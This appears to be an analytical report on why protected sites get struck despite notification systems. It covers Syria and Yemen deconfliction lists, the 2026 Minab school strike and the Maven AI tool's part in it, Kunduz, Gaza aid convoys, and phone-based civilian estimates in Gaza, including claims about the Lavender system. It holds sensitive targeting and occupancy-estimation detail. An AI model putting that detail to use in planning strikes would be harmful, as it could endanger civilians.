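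### How hospitals and Russia left the system

Doctors had to decide whether to share their coordinates without knowing any of this. Hamza al-Khatib, who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo in 2016, asked a UN representative whether the UN would blame Russia if Russia received the hospital's coordinates and then bombed it. The representative would not promise this, and al-Khatib refused to share the coordinates. He believes the hospital survived because he refused. He may be right, but the two hospitals in Daret Ezzeh also refused, and Russian jets bombed both.

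Obaida Dandoush, who worked for the charity supporting those two hospitals, gave a different reason for refusing. Dandoush told Abyad that they would have joined if the system had produced results, but that the attacks were happening whether or not a hospital shared its location. Instead, hospital staff followed warnings from flight spotters and rescue workers, and reduced operations or evacuated when the danger grew. The first hospital had reduced its operations the day before the attack, and when the bombs hit it, staff at the second ran to the basement. Nobody at either hospital was hurt.

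Many hospitals were less free to refuse because, according to Al-Khalil, many international donors would not support a medical facility unless it joined the system. Donors may have seen this as a safety requirement, but doctors who believed that joining made an attack more likely had to accept that risk or lose the funding.

Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, told the Times that notification can work if a loud and reliable investigation follows every attack, so that the people firing expect consequences. Syria's system had no such investigations. The Syrian Network for Human Rights asked the UN in July 2019 to reveal which of the bombed facilities had been on the list, but got no answer.

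In June 2020 Russia withdrew from the system. OCHA could no longer count on Russia to receive new coordinates or pass them to Syria, and hospitals that had joined mainly to create evidence lost much of their reason to take part. Comparing attacks before and after the withdrawal cannot show whether the list had been causing them, because Russia and Turkey had agreed on a ceasefire in March and attacks would have fallen that summer anyway.

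### Yemen's hospitals and a detention centre that nobody had listed

Lowcock said in October 2018 that a similar system in Yemen had "proven largely effective" in sparing the aid operation from accidental harm, and that the UN could not deliver aid safely without it. The Century Foundation cites counts from late 2018 of 64,000 listed sites in Yemen and 778 in Syria. Chatham House gives a figure of 28,000 for Yemen. The two Yemen counts may differ because they are from different years or treat duplicate entries differently.

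The coalition still hit medical sites after it had been given their locations. In October 2015 air strikes destroyed an MSF-supported hospital in Haydan, in northern Yemen. In August 2016 another strike hit an MSF-supported hospital in Abs and killed 19 people. MSF said it had given the coalition the coordinates of both hospitals. After the attack on Abs, it withdrew its staff from six hospitals in the north.

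The idea that the list was used to find hospitals to attack is less plausible here than in Syria, because the coalition cooperated with the UN, accepted entries onto the list and, if Lowcock was right, avoided most of the aid operation's sites. It seems more likely that the coordinates did not reach the pilots in time, or that somebody decided to strike anyway. Without cockpit recordings like those from Idlib, it is hard to say which.

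A list can also fail when an attacker cites a building's absence from it to defend a strike. A later coalition air strike, on a detention facility in Saada in January 2022, killed more than 80 people. The coalition responded that the building was not on the no-strike list it had agreed with OCHA and that the ICRC had not reported it, although the law also protects unlisted buildings.

The defence fits aid workers' fear that armies rely on the lists instead of their own intelligence. The detainees in Saada could not send OCHA a form themselves, so they depended on their Houthi guards or a visiting organisation to send it. The Houthis were at war with the coalition that would have received it. A list that aid organisations compile will tend to leave out such people, so treating its gaps as permission to strike is most dangerous for the civilians with the fewest outside contacts.

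### The gaps in Ukraine and Sudan

The recent attacks in Ukraine and Sudan are harder to analyse because less is public about them. If only some of the ten UN warehouses that Russia hit in Ukraine in 2026 were on OCHA's list, Russia evidently had another way of finding the rest.

In Sudan, both sides fly drones and both had notice of the two WFP trucks attacked outside Dilling, so the list of who was notified does not help identify the attacker. Because a convoy moves, unlike a hospital, its location when attacked may indicate how the attackers found it. If the trucks were running hours late or had taken a detour, and the drone was waiting at the notified place and time, the attackers had probably seen the notice. If the drone found the trucks somewhere they were not supposed to be, the attackers had probably been tracking them from the air. The trucks' GPS records and the drivers' accounts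 could show which happened.

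## Cases where protective information did not reach the people who fired

In Idlib, the attackers probably knew where most of the hospitals were and bombed them anyway. Other strikes on protected sites seem to have happened because the people who fired did not know what the place was, although somebody else in their military did. These cases are the strongest evidence against strict separation, because withholding protective information from strike planners would deliberately create the same ignorance. The deadliest was the American missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign.

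### A school on an old naval base

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026). They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The base next door stayed in use, and some of its officers sent their children to the school.

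An American analyst flagged in 2019 that the building had become a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst did so in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official similarly said that word of the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

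The target database was the Modernized Integrated Database, which under the 2015 instruction also held the no-strike entries. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst's note was therefore not entered in the database, so it was missing from both the targeting records and the protective ones.

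In February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, used that entry to create the coordinates for the strike. The 2015 instruction had told staff to use target lists to decide where to look first for protected sites. The base had probably been on a target list for years, so if staff had followed the instruction, the school beside it should have been among the first places they checked.

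The 28th was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. News of bombs on Tehran came at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and headed to the supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

Investigators commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base. The missing note matters more because the school itself was the aim point. A correct entry would very probably have removed it from the list, whereas if the missile had been aimed at a barracks next door, a planner who knew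 about the school might still have judged the strike acceptable or moved it to the night.

It is less clear whether anyone could have stopped the attack once it had begun. Just Security describes three missiles. In its account, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first, and the second hit that room. The UN investigators counted two missiles, and AP could not establish how many hit the school. If there was a gap between the missiles, the teachers on the phone had the information that CENTCOM lacked but no way to pass it on.

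### The warnings that commanders did have

Minab was only partly a case of information not being delivered. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who said senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

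This account fits with the story of the 2019 note because the two concern different information. The note identifying the building as a school apparently never reached the commanders, but the warnings about the age of the records did. A commander who read those warnings would not have learned that there was a school in Minab, but would have had good reason to order a fresh look at the older targets, and that would have revealed the playground.

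The military had at least two more chances to check the target. Reviewers would normally have gone over a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Commanders can also request target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but nobody has said publicly whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

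Wes Bryant, who advised on targeting at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence until 2025, said in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated images. Targeting staff were supposed to start with these images, then compare them with other intelligence and with a view of the site as close to live as possible. Bryant also told AP that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that cuts to the centre stopped its work on updating the list. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre's staff had fallen from 40 to nine.

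How much the commanders knew also affects how blameworthy the strike was. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security agreed that the failure to verify was unlawful, but thought a war crimes case unlikely unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the wrong label. In September, UN investigators went further. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the news site Antiwar.com, quotes their finding that the United States acted recklessly and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". CNN's account supports the finding of recklessness, but the warnings it describes were general and did not identify a particular target as a school.

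### Humans, Maven, or both

In the first weeks, many critics blamed AI for choosing the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for the news site Semafor on 18 March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign disagreed. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target from a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, as well as public information about the school that Reuters found simply by scanning Iranian business listings. In this account, AI would have been less likely to make the mistake because it can take in far more material.

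In September, Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon review, citing people involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, says investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Drawing up lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

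The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Semafor's sources addressed where the error came from, and nobody has since disputed that people left the wrong label in the database. Bloomberg's sources also addressed why nobody caught it. Both can be right if analysts made the mistake years earlier and Maven then quickly passed it on to people who trusted the result. Just Security raised this possibility in the spring, suggesting that the software may have made an old error look like confident analysis. If Semafor's sources meant that AI had no part in handling targets like this one, their account seems to have been wrong, or at least incomplete.

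Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight on this point, because its sources had worked on the review and had six more months of evidence. But they were anonymous, and officials in an internal review may have reasons to prefer one culprit over another. Blaming software is convenient because software can't be disciplined. In neither account did Maven order the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but that was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation.

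Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, those staff and Palantir each thought the other was checking the data. A user who wrongly believes that the software checks the age of the data will take the lack of a warning as a sign that the data is current, so the clearance effect can arise even when there is no protective check.

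An ordinary protective check might not have helped much either. If the database listed the school building only as part of a naval base, a search for protected sites around the aim point would have missed it. None of the published accounts says whether the school was on the no-strike list or whether anyone ran such a search.

### The dead, and the report on how they died

Iran restricted foreign reporters and cut off the internet, so counts of the dead took time to stabilize. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the figure from Minab's prosecutor, the lowest of the later counts.

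| Count | Deaths | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician |
| UN investigators, in EconoTimes | 157 | 123 of them children |
| Airwars, in Associated Press | 157–168 | 157 identified: 123 children and 34 adults |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Pupils, teachers and parents |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | Most of them children |
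| Klare | Over 170 | Mostly students |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | Includes "scores of civilians" |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The best-supported figure is 157, because Airwars, a London group that tracks harm from air strikes, spent months identifying each person. It is a minimum, since some bodies were beyond recognition. The figure of 182 may come from misreading the state media's total of 168 as the number of children. The prosecutor's categories add up to 155, one short of the stated total.

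The US military has been much slower to account for the Minab strike than it was after a drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, when it accepted responsibility in less than a month. Within a week of the Minab strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment pointed to an American missile. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted the investigation's findings in April, and CENTCOM kept the report for further review. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the school's destruction "correlated" with a US attack.

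By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally examine all the available intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the failures went back years. The sources also said CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews about how protective information had failed to reach planners, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

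Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report appears not to have been published as of early December 2026. Most of what is known about the 2019 note, the warnings and Maven's part therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the report could change that account.

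### A no-strike list that stayed on the ground in Kunduz

A US AC-130 gunship killed 42 people at the MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, and the US military published an investigation of the attack. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military, most recently a few days before the attack. The hospital was on the no-strike list, which headquarters at Bagram air base could access.

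According to the investigation, the crew took off early to answer an urgent call and missed the usual briefing, so they did not have the list. The aircraft's communications equipment then failed, so headquarters could not send it data. Afghan forces wanted a strike on a building the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. When the crew entered the building's coordinates, the aiming system pointed to an open field because the aircraft had moved away from its planned position to avoid a missile threat. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the description they had been given and settled on the hospital.

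The list never reached the aircraft, but headquarters at Bagram had it and could still have used it to save the hospital. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The coordinates were the hospital's, but nobody at Bagram recognised them or compared them with the list. MSF phoned about 12 minutes into the attack, and headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening. By then the gunship had stopped firing.

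The Kunduz case is better evidence about the last step, in which somebody has to connect an entry on the list with a particular strike. Organisational separation played little part, since MSF had told the right army, the army had listed the site, and the same headquarters had access to the list and oversaw the mission. The account comes from the army's own investigation, and no independent inquiry followed MSF's request for one. But an army trying to excuse itself is unlikely to have invented the detail about the minute's notice.

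### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen one after another in central Gaza, killing seven aid workers. They had just escorted food trucks to a warehouse, on a journey the charity had coordinated with the Israeli military in advance.

The Israeli military's inquiry, published within days, found that officers higher up knew about the plan but that its details did not reach the cell directing the drone. The cell had seen a gunman on one of the trucks and believed that armed men had then got into the cars. The aid workers' cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not detect it in the dark. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces who reviewed the case for the Australian government, also concluded that the military had not knowingly targeted the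 charity. He thought the presence of armed local guards with the convoy had probably added to the confusion.

In this case, the information did not get from the officers who coordinated the journey to the cell that watched it. Besides coordinates, the cell needed to know that the aid workers would leave the warehouse in their own cars, roughly when, and who was guarding them. Unlike a hospital's entry, which can stay in a database for years, a convoy's plan is useful for one evening and has to reach whoever is on duty.

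The cell that attacked the World Central Kitchen cars did not have the convoy's plan. This made the mistake easier to make, but stricter identification might have prevented it even without the plan. The cell attacked three cars because it believed there were gunmen in them, and its drone hit the second after survivors from the first had moved into it. Even if the cell had never heard of World Central Kitchen, it should have needed better evidence before attacking. The Israeli military said the strikes also broke its own rules, and it dismissed two officers.

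### Other notified sites hit in Gaza

The World Central Kitchen attack was one of eight attacks on aid convoys and premises in Gaza that Human Rights Watch described in a May 2024 report. In each case, aid organisations had given the Israeli authorities the coordinates. The attacks killed at least 15 people, two of them children, and wounded at least 16 others. Human Rights Watch found that none of the organisations received a warning.

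Eight attacks are too many to dismiss notification failures as one officer's lapse. But in most of them, nobody outside the Israeli military can say where the information stopped, or whether it stopped at all. Planners may never have seen the coordinates, or they may have seen them and decided to strike something nearby, misjudged the weapon's effects, or not cared. Human Rights Watch chose attacks on places whose locations the military had been given, so its report cannot show what share of such places were hit or whether notification had protected the others.

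On 18 January 2024, an air strike hit a guesthouse used by two charities, the International Rescue Committee and Medical Aid for Palestinians. The charities said that the Israeli military had confirmed the location as a protected site the month before. They also said it later gave them several conflicting explanations, including an attempt to hit a target next door and a bomb with a defective tail fin. These explanations leave it unclear whether the information about the site failed to reach the people who fired. A defective tail fin could have caused the bomb to hit the guesthouse even if they had its coordinates. If the target was next door, the planner may have known about the guesthouse and got the damage estimate wrong.

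To show that protective information did not reach the people who fired, an investigator needs to know what information the planner or crew had. For Kunduz and World Central Kitchen, the evidence comes from the armies' own accounts, and for Minab it comes from officials who talked to reporters. An army has a reason to say that a message was lost, since that sounds better than a decision to fire on an aid site. Investigators should therefore ask for the message logs before accepting this explanation.

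### What would have helped

A shared database would have helped most at Minab. If the 2019 note had gone automatically into the target database, the people developing targets would at least have found two contradictory entries. The school had a public website, so the usual objection to sharing protective information, that it reveals locations, hardly applies. A shared list would have helped less in Kunduz, where headquarters already had one. A database of fixed sites would not have shown the three moving cars in Gaza.

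A one-way alert would have covered more of the failures. It would automate the separate cell that holds the hospital list and answers planners' questions, so planners would not have to remember to ask. At Kunduz, a program comparing the crew's coordinates with the no-strike list could have raised the alarm within seconds, and headquarters had about a minute to respond. That would have been enough only if someone could reach the crew and the crew was willing to wait. In the World Central Kitchen case, the alert would have had to compare the cars' position with the convoy's planned route and timing, which is harder but feasible.

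For Minab, the alert would have needed to draw on more than the military's own records. Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. If it had flagged 50 of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets, and each took an analyst half an hour to examine, the review would have taken 25 hours, or about one shift for three people. The base was a fixed target that planners had known about for years, so they could have done this review long before the war.

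The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes the military has since made to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. CENTCOM has also added more public information to its targeting process. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and the planner drops the target, the old label stays in the database until the responsible agency changes it, and another planner who uses the database without Maven could repeat the mistake.

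Such alerts can work even when the files and their managers are separate. The three cases are therefore strong evidence against blocking all information between civilian protection and targeting, but much weaker evidence against keeping separate records with a reliable way to send warnings. They also do not show that failing to deliver information kills more people than misusing it, because an army is more likely to admit that it lost a message than that it used a charity's form to find a target.

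An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. If CNN's sources are right, commanders at Minab had already bypassed warnings about old intelligence, and they might have bypassed one more. Someone with the authority to hold a target until it was reviewed again could have made a difference, but only with enough staff. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. At ten minutes per target, one person would have needed almost seven days of nonstop work to review the first day's list. In Kunduz, the officers at headquarters presumably had the authority to call off the attack but did not know that it was hitting a hospital.

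A limit on the age of images would have been simpler than any of this, and nobody would have needed to know about the school. The 2015 instruction already had such a limit for damage estimates, which normally allowed photographs up to 90 days old. The images behind the Minab strike were seven years old, according to The New York Times. An officer with the power to refuse any fixed target with images that old would have stopped the strike because of their age alone, and an analyst would then have looked again and found the school.

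## Estimating how many civilians remain: the system used in Gaza

At Minab and Kunduz, the people who fired lacked information that others in their military had. In Gaza, Israel's military built a live map of where it thought civilians were, and commanders could consult it before attacking. The information reached the people planning strikes, so the doubts are about how accurate it was and what officers did with it.

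On 13 October 2023 the military told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to go south within 24 hours. It tracked their mobile phones to see whether they went. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the system in detail, based on press reports, officials' statements, interviews and data the military had put online, apparently by mistake.

### From phone signals to coloured blocks

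Journalists who visited the control room in Beersheba, at the headquarters of the military's Southern Command, saw a map of Gaza on large screens. It showed 620 blocks (623 in some later reports) and labelled hospitals, mosques and shelters. A phone that is switched on connects to nearby towers, which gives its approximate location. The system reportedly included more than one million phones. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, so the system apparently covered nearly all of them.

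The military estimated what share of residents remained in each block by comparing phone and Wi-Fi activity there with pre-war levels, according to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis based on press reports. In October 2023, red marked crowded blocks, and green and yellow marked blocks that had largely emptied. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a different color key in December. Green then meant that up to 75% of residents had left. Taken literally, this means that at least 250 people remained in a green block that normally housed 1,000. Blue meant that a block in the south held up to three times its normal population.

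The closest thing to a public document about the system is the data that Human Rights Watch found in May 2024 in the source code of the military's evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, civilian movements, whether Israeli troops were present, a running total of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families. The troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it, but the data resembled what journalists had described.

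If the data did come from this system, the military did not keep separate records for protecting civilians and for fighting, because the same file held population figures and attack counts. The purpose of the surnames is less clear, since they could help an officer work out whom to phone about leaving or help an intelligence analyst connect a wanted man to a block.

### Telling people where to go

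Few people dispute that the military used the map to direct warnings. ABC News reported that when a week-long truce ended on 1 December 2023, the military published a version with numbered blocks so that it could tell particular neighbourhoods to leave. Its leaflets carried a QR code that linked to the map. The military says it also sent about 15 million text messages and 12 million recorded calls, and made more than 40,000 personal calls, according to MPR News' *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos* (2023). Mandelblit, an Israeli official, told NPR (2023) that "the only thing that we try to do is to protect their lives".

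The warnings were often hard to follow. The Guardian's *IDF evacuation maps* (2023) shows a leaflet for the town of Bani Suheila whose listed blocks did not fully match the area circled on the map. One day in December, leaflets told people in eastern Khan Younis to flee to Rafah, and the next day new leaflets told them to stay in shelters and schools. Human Rights Watch compared two maps and showed that in July 2024 the military sent people to the west of Gaza City, then ordered them out within 24 hours. CNN verified three Israeli strikes on areas the military had told people to flee to.

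None of this shows that the warnings had a hidden purpose, since a hurried army could make all of these mistakes while trying to protect people. But someone with a flat battery could not open the block map and was also missing from the phone count, so the system was most likely to overlook the people least likely to have received a warning. Paper leaflets helped, but opening the map through the QR code required internet access, which few people in Gaza had.

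By 2025 the work went beyond sending warnings. Israel Hayom's *Inside the IDF's plan to relocate 1 million Gazans* (2025) describes a Population Relocation Unit in Southern Command that mapped the population, gathered intelligence on it and coordinated efforts to make it move. Those efforts began with leaflets and text messages and ended with artillery fire, which the newspaper describes as the clearest message to residents. Erez Weiner, a reserve brigadier general who led Southern Command's operational planning team during the war, said the process included "monitoring and verifying" that people were moving. A senior Southern Command official told JNS, in *IDF prepares for next stages of unprecedented Gaza evacuation effort*, that the goal was to protect civilians. The official may have been sincere, but shelling people until they leave is hard to call purely protective, even if staying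 would have been more dangerous.

### Deciding that a block had emptied

There is good evidence that the map also informed military operations. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told The New York Times in October 2023 that the system was not "100 percent perfect" but "gives you the information you need to make a decision". Officers told visiting journalists that the military used the map to help decide what it could do in a given place and which types of weapon to use.

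A senior officer gave Lappin more detail in *How the IDF is reducing civilian casualties in Gaza*. In this account, the control centre "primarily serves a humanitarian purpose" and lets commanders judge how "clean" a sector is before any strike or manoeuvre. Air, ground and naval units all had access to the information. Although anonymous, the officer was defending the system in a sympathetic article, so had little reason to invent a military use for it.

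The officer evidently saw no conflict between the two purposes. Often there is none, because a high estimate of the civilians remaining gives a planner a reason to hold fire, but a planner may also decide to go ahead because the estimate is low. Empty blocks help an army in other ways too. Israel Hayom reports that evacuating Rafah and Khan Younis let Israeli divisions manoeuvre more easily and reduced the risk to soldiers and civilians.

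Lappin also reports that the control centre used information from international aid organisations, but does not say what the organisations supplied or whether they knew that commanders would consult it before strikes. If they did not know, this is the kind of reuse that the Norwegian Refugee Council wants agreements with armies to rule out. Withholding the information could also have done harm, because commanders might then have thought a block was empty when an aid group knew that 300 people were sheltering there.

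### Counting the people in one house

The most serious claim about the estimates is that officers used them to decide whether to bomb particular homes. Abraham (2024) makes this claim in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call that Green Social Thought republished. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, a program called Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, and tracking software alerted staff when a marked person came home. Staff then needed to know how many other people were in the house. In earlier wars, they had spent a long time finding out. After 7 October 2023, they largely relied on software that estimated how many people had lived there before the war, using the building's size and a list of residents, and then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood's population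 that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as having five. To save time, staff did not watch the house to check whether the estimate was right.

Commanders had set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill, so a low estimate of how many remained in a house could bring it under the limit. Abraham's sources said the limit for a junior suspect was 15 or 20 in the first weeks. One said it later dropped to five for a time, which made attacks difficult because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it".

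The evidence for this use is weaker than for the other two. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) says the military used digital tools to estimate how many civilians were in an area before an attack, and the data from the website appeared to relate partly to projecting harm from attacks. Both support the claim that the military made this calculation for whole areas. The claim that it did so for single houses rests on the accounts of anonymous officers. Just Security also describes this use, but it relies on press reports and so does not independently confirm it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

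The officers' account of the method is still fairly credible because it is specific and the method needs only a resident list and evacuation percentages, which the military is known to have had. It is less certain how often staff relied on the estimate alone, because officers who were troubled by what they saw are more likely to talk to a journalist and may have worked on the worst cases.

### What a switched-off phone does to the estimate

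A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a block had 1,000 residents and 250 active phones before the war, and now has 50 active phones. Because a fifth as many phones are active, the system estimates that a fifth of the residents, or 200 people, remain.

Now suppose half the people who stayed with phones cannot charge them. The 50 active phones then represent 100 phones still in the block, and 400 people remain. In general, the true number of people is the estimate divided by the share of phones still in the block that are on. If one in five is on, the true number is five times the estimate.

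The same error affects the estimate for each building. Suppose the block has 50 buildings that each housed 20 people before the war. The software multiplies 20 by one-fifth and assigns four occupants to every building.

| Actual situation in the block | People remaining | People in each building | Software's figure for each building |
|---|---|---|---|
| All remaining phones are on | 200 | 4 on average | 4 |
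| Half the remaining phones are off | 400 | 8 on average | 4 |
| Half are off, and everyone shelters in ten buildings | 400 | 40 in ten buildings, none in the other 40 | 4 |

With a limit of five civilians, the software's figure would allow a strike on any of these buildings. In the second row, the average building holds eight people, which is over the limit. In the third row, a strike on an occupied building could kill 40 people, twice the highest limit that Abraham's sources gave for a junior suspect. They said the military approved strikes expected to kill hundreds when the target was a senior commander. Just Security also says that people in a war tend to gather in large groups rather than spread out evenly. One of Abraham's sources recalled a strike on a house where several families were hiding together without the army's knowledge.

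A more careful damage estimate would not correct the error. If a planner chose a smaller bomb expected to kill half the people in a building, the estimate would fall from four deaths to two, but the true figure in the second row would fall from eight to four. Over 100 such strikes, the files would show 200 expected deaths when the planner should have expected 400.

Abraham's sources complained that the software even produced fractions of people. An average can be a fraction, so 4.4 people is a valid result, but it is a mistake to use an average as if it were a count. In the third row, for example, even the correct average of eight would be wrong for every building on the block.

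An outdated census would add to the error. Just Security notes that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were not yet born when the ten-year-old figures were current. A block with 1,000 people in the census might therefore have had about 1,300 when the war began. If 40% of them stayed, 520 people would remain rather than 400. The phone ratio already allows for people without phones, such as children. But the estimate would be too low if those who stay have fewer phones than those who leave, as might happen when elderly or disabled people remain behind.

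The system could also overcount, since a family might leave a spare phone switched on at home or a resident might own two. But Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, the territory's only power station had stopped working, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network. In those conditions, missing people who had stayed was probably a much bigger problem than overcounting.

The military could have reduced the error by checking whether the missing phones had reappeared elsewhere. In the example, 200 of the original 250 phones are no longer active in the block. If 150 of them have reappeared in the south, 50 are unaccounted for. Adding those to the 50 phones still active in the block gives 100 phones and 400 people, which is the correct number in this example. In practice this method would often overestimate, because some phones would have run out of battery in the south, but an overestimate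 is the safer error when the purpose is to protect civilians. The public accounts do not show whether the system made this correction.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says that people make the decisions and that its tools support precautions. It told the Guardian that its procedures required an individual assessment of each target's expected military advantage and civilian harm. It said these assessments used "a variety of assessment methods and intelligence gathering measures", and that commanders judged proportionality on everything they knew before the strike. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a statement to The Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it said its data tools had "minimised collateral damage", and an intelligence official said an officer had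 to approve every recommendation.

If these statements are accurate, the officers who said nobody checked the houses were describing breaches of procedure or exceptions. But the statements do not rule out the method itself, because a planner could make an individual assessment of a house by entering its address and reading off the figure of four. Human approval wouldn't correct that figure. Even a conscientious commander would be weighing the wrong number of expected deaths against the value of the target.

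Just Security suggests a better defence: early in the war, the military may have had no feasible way to get more precise information, so a statistical estimate was better than nothing. This is plausible for urgent strikes but less convincing as a general rule, because dozens of drones were watching Gaza's cities and, according to Just Security, the military could observe any building within minutes. Watching 100 houses a day for two hours each would take 200 drone-hours, or about nine drones flying around the clock. That is a substantial use of drones, and their footage would miss people who stayed indoors, but it might well show several families living in a house expected to hold four people.

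In 2002 Israel killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh in a strike that also killed 14 bystanders. A government commission later concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had devoted enough resources to examining the expected harm.

The military could also have checked its estimates after strikes. Just Security cites reports that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, and that American officers and people inside the military warned senior commanders that the method was inaccurate. Checking even 50 bombed houses would have helped. If staff had found an average of eight people where the software had estimated four, they could have doubled later estimates until they found the cause of the error.

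### Both protective and part of targeting

Warning people and checking whether they had left were protective uses of the system, even when done badly. But commanders also received the results before strikes, which made the system part of the targeting process. Officers described this second role to journalists within days of the first evacuation order, so it did not develop later by accident.

The clearance effect is the best supported of the four ways protective information can go wrong. An underestimate allows strikes that an accurate count would have stopped. Abraham's sources said the military knew the method made such errors but adopted it because it was faster. Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

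How many extra strikes the estimates allowed depends on what officers would have done without them. If officers had checked every house, as in earlier wars, they could not have approved nearly as many strikes, so the estimates probably made a large difference. But one of Abraham's sources said that in the first week officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage". If the alternative was no check at all, even a poor estimate may have prevented some strikes, especially while the limit was five deaths. Commanders also chose the permissive limits, and when the limit was 15, even a perfectly accurate count would not have prevented a strike expected to kill 15 people.

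The evidence for target finding is weaker. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a separate tool that used phone locations to alert operators when a marked person arrived somewhere. The evacuation map used the same kind of data, but that does not show that it helped find anyone. One of Abraham's sources linked the expansion of the target list partly to the smaller number of civilians in the north. This suggests that the evacuation made the military more willing to strike people it had already marked, which is closer to a clearance effect.

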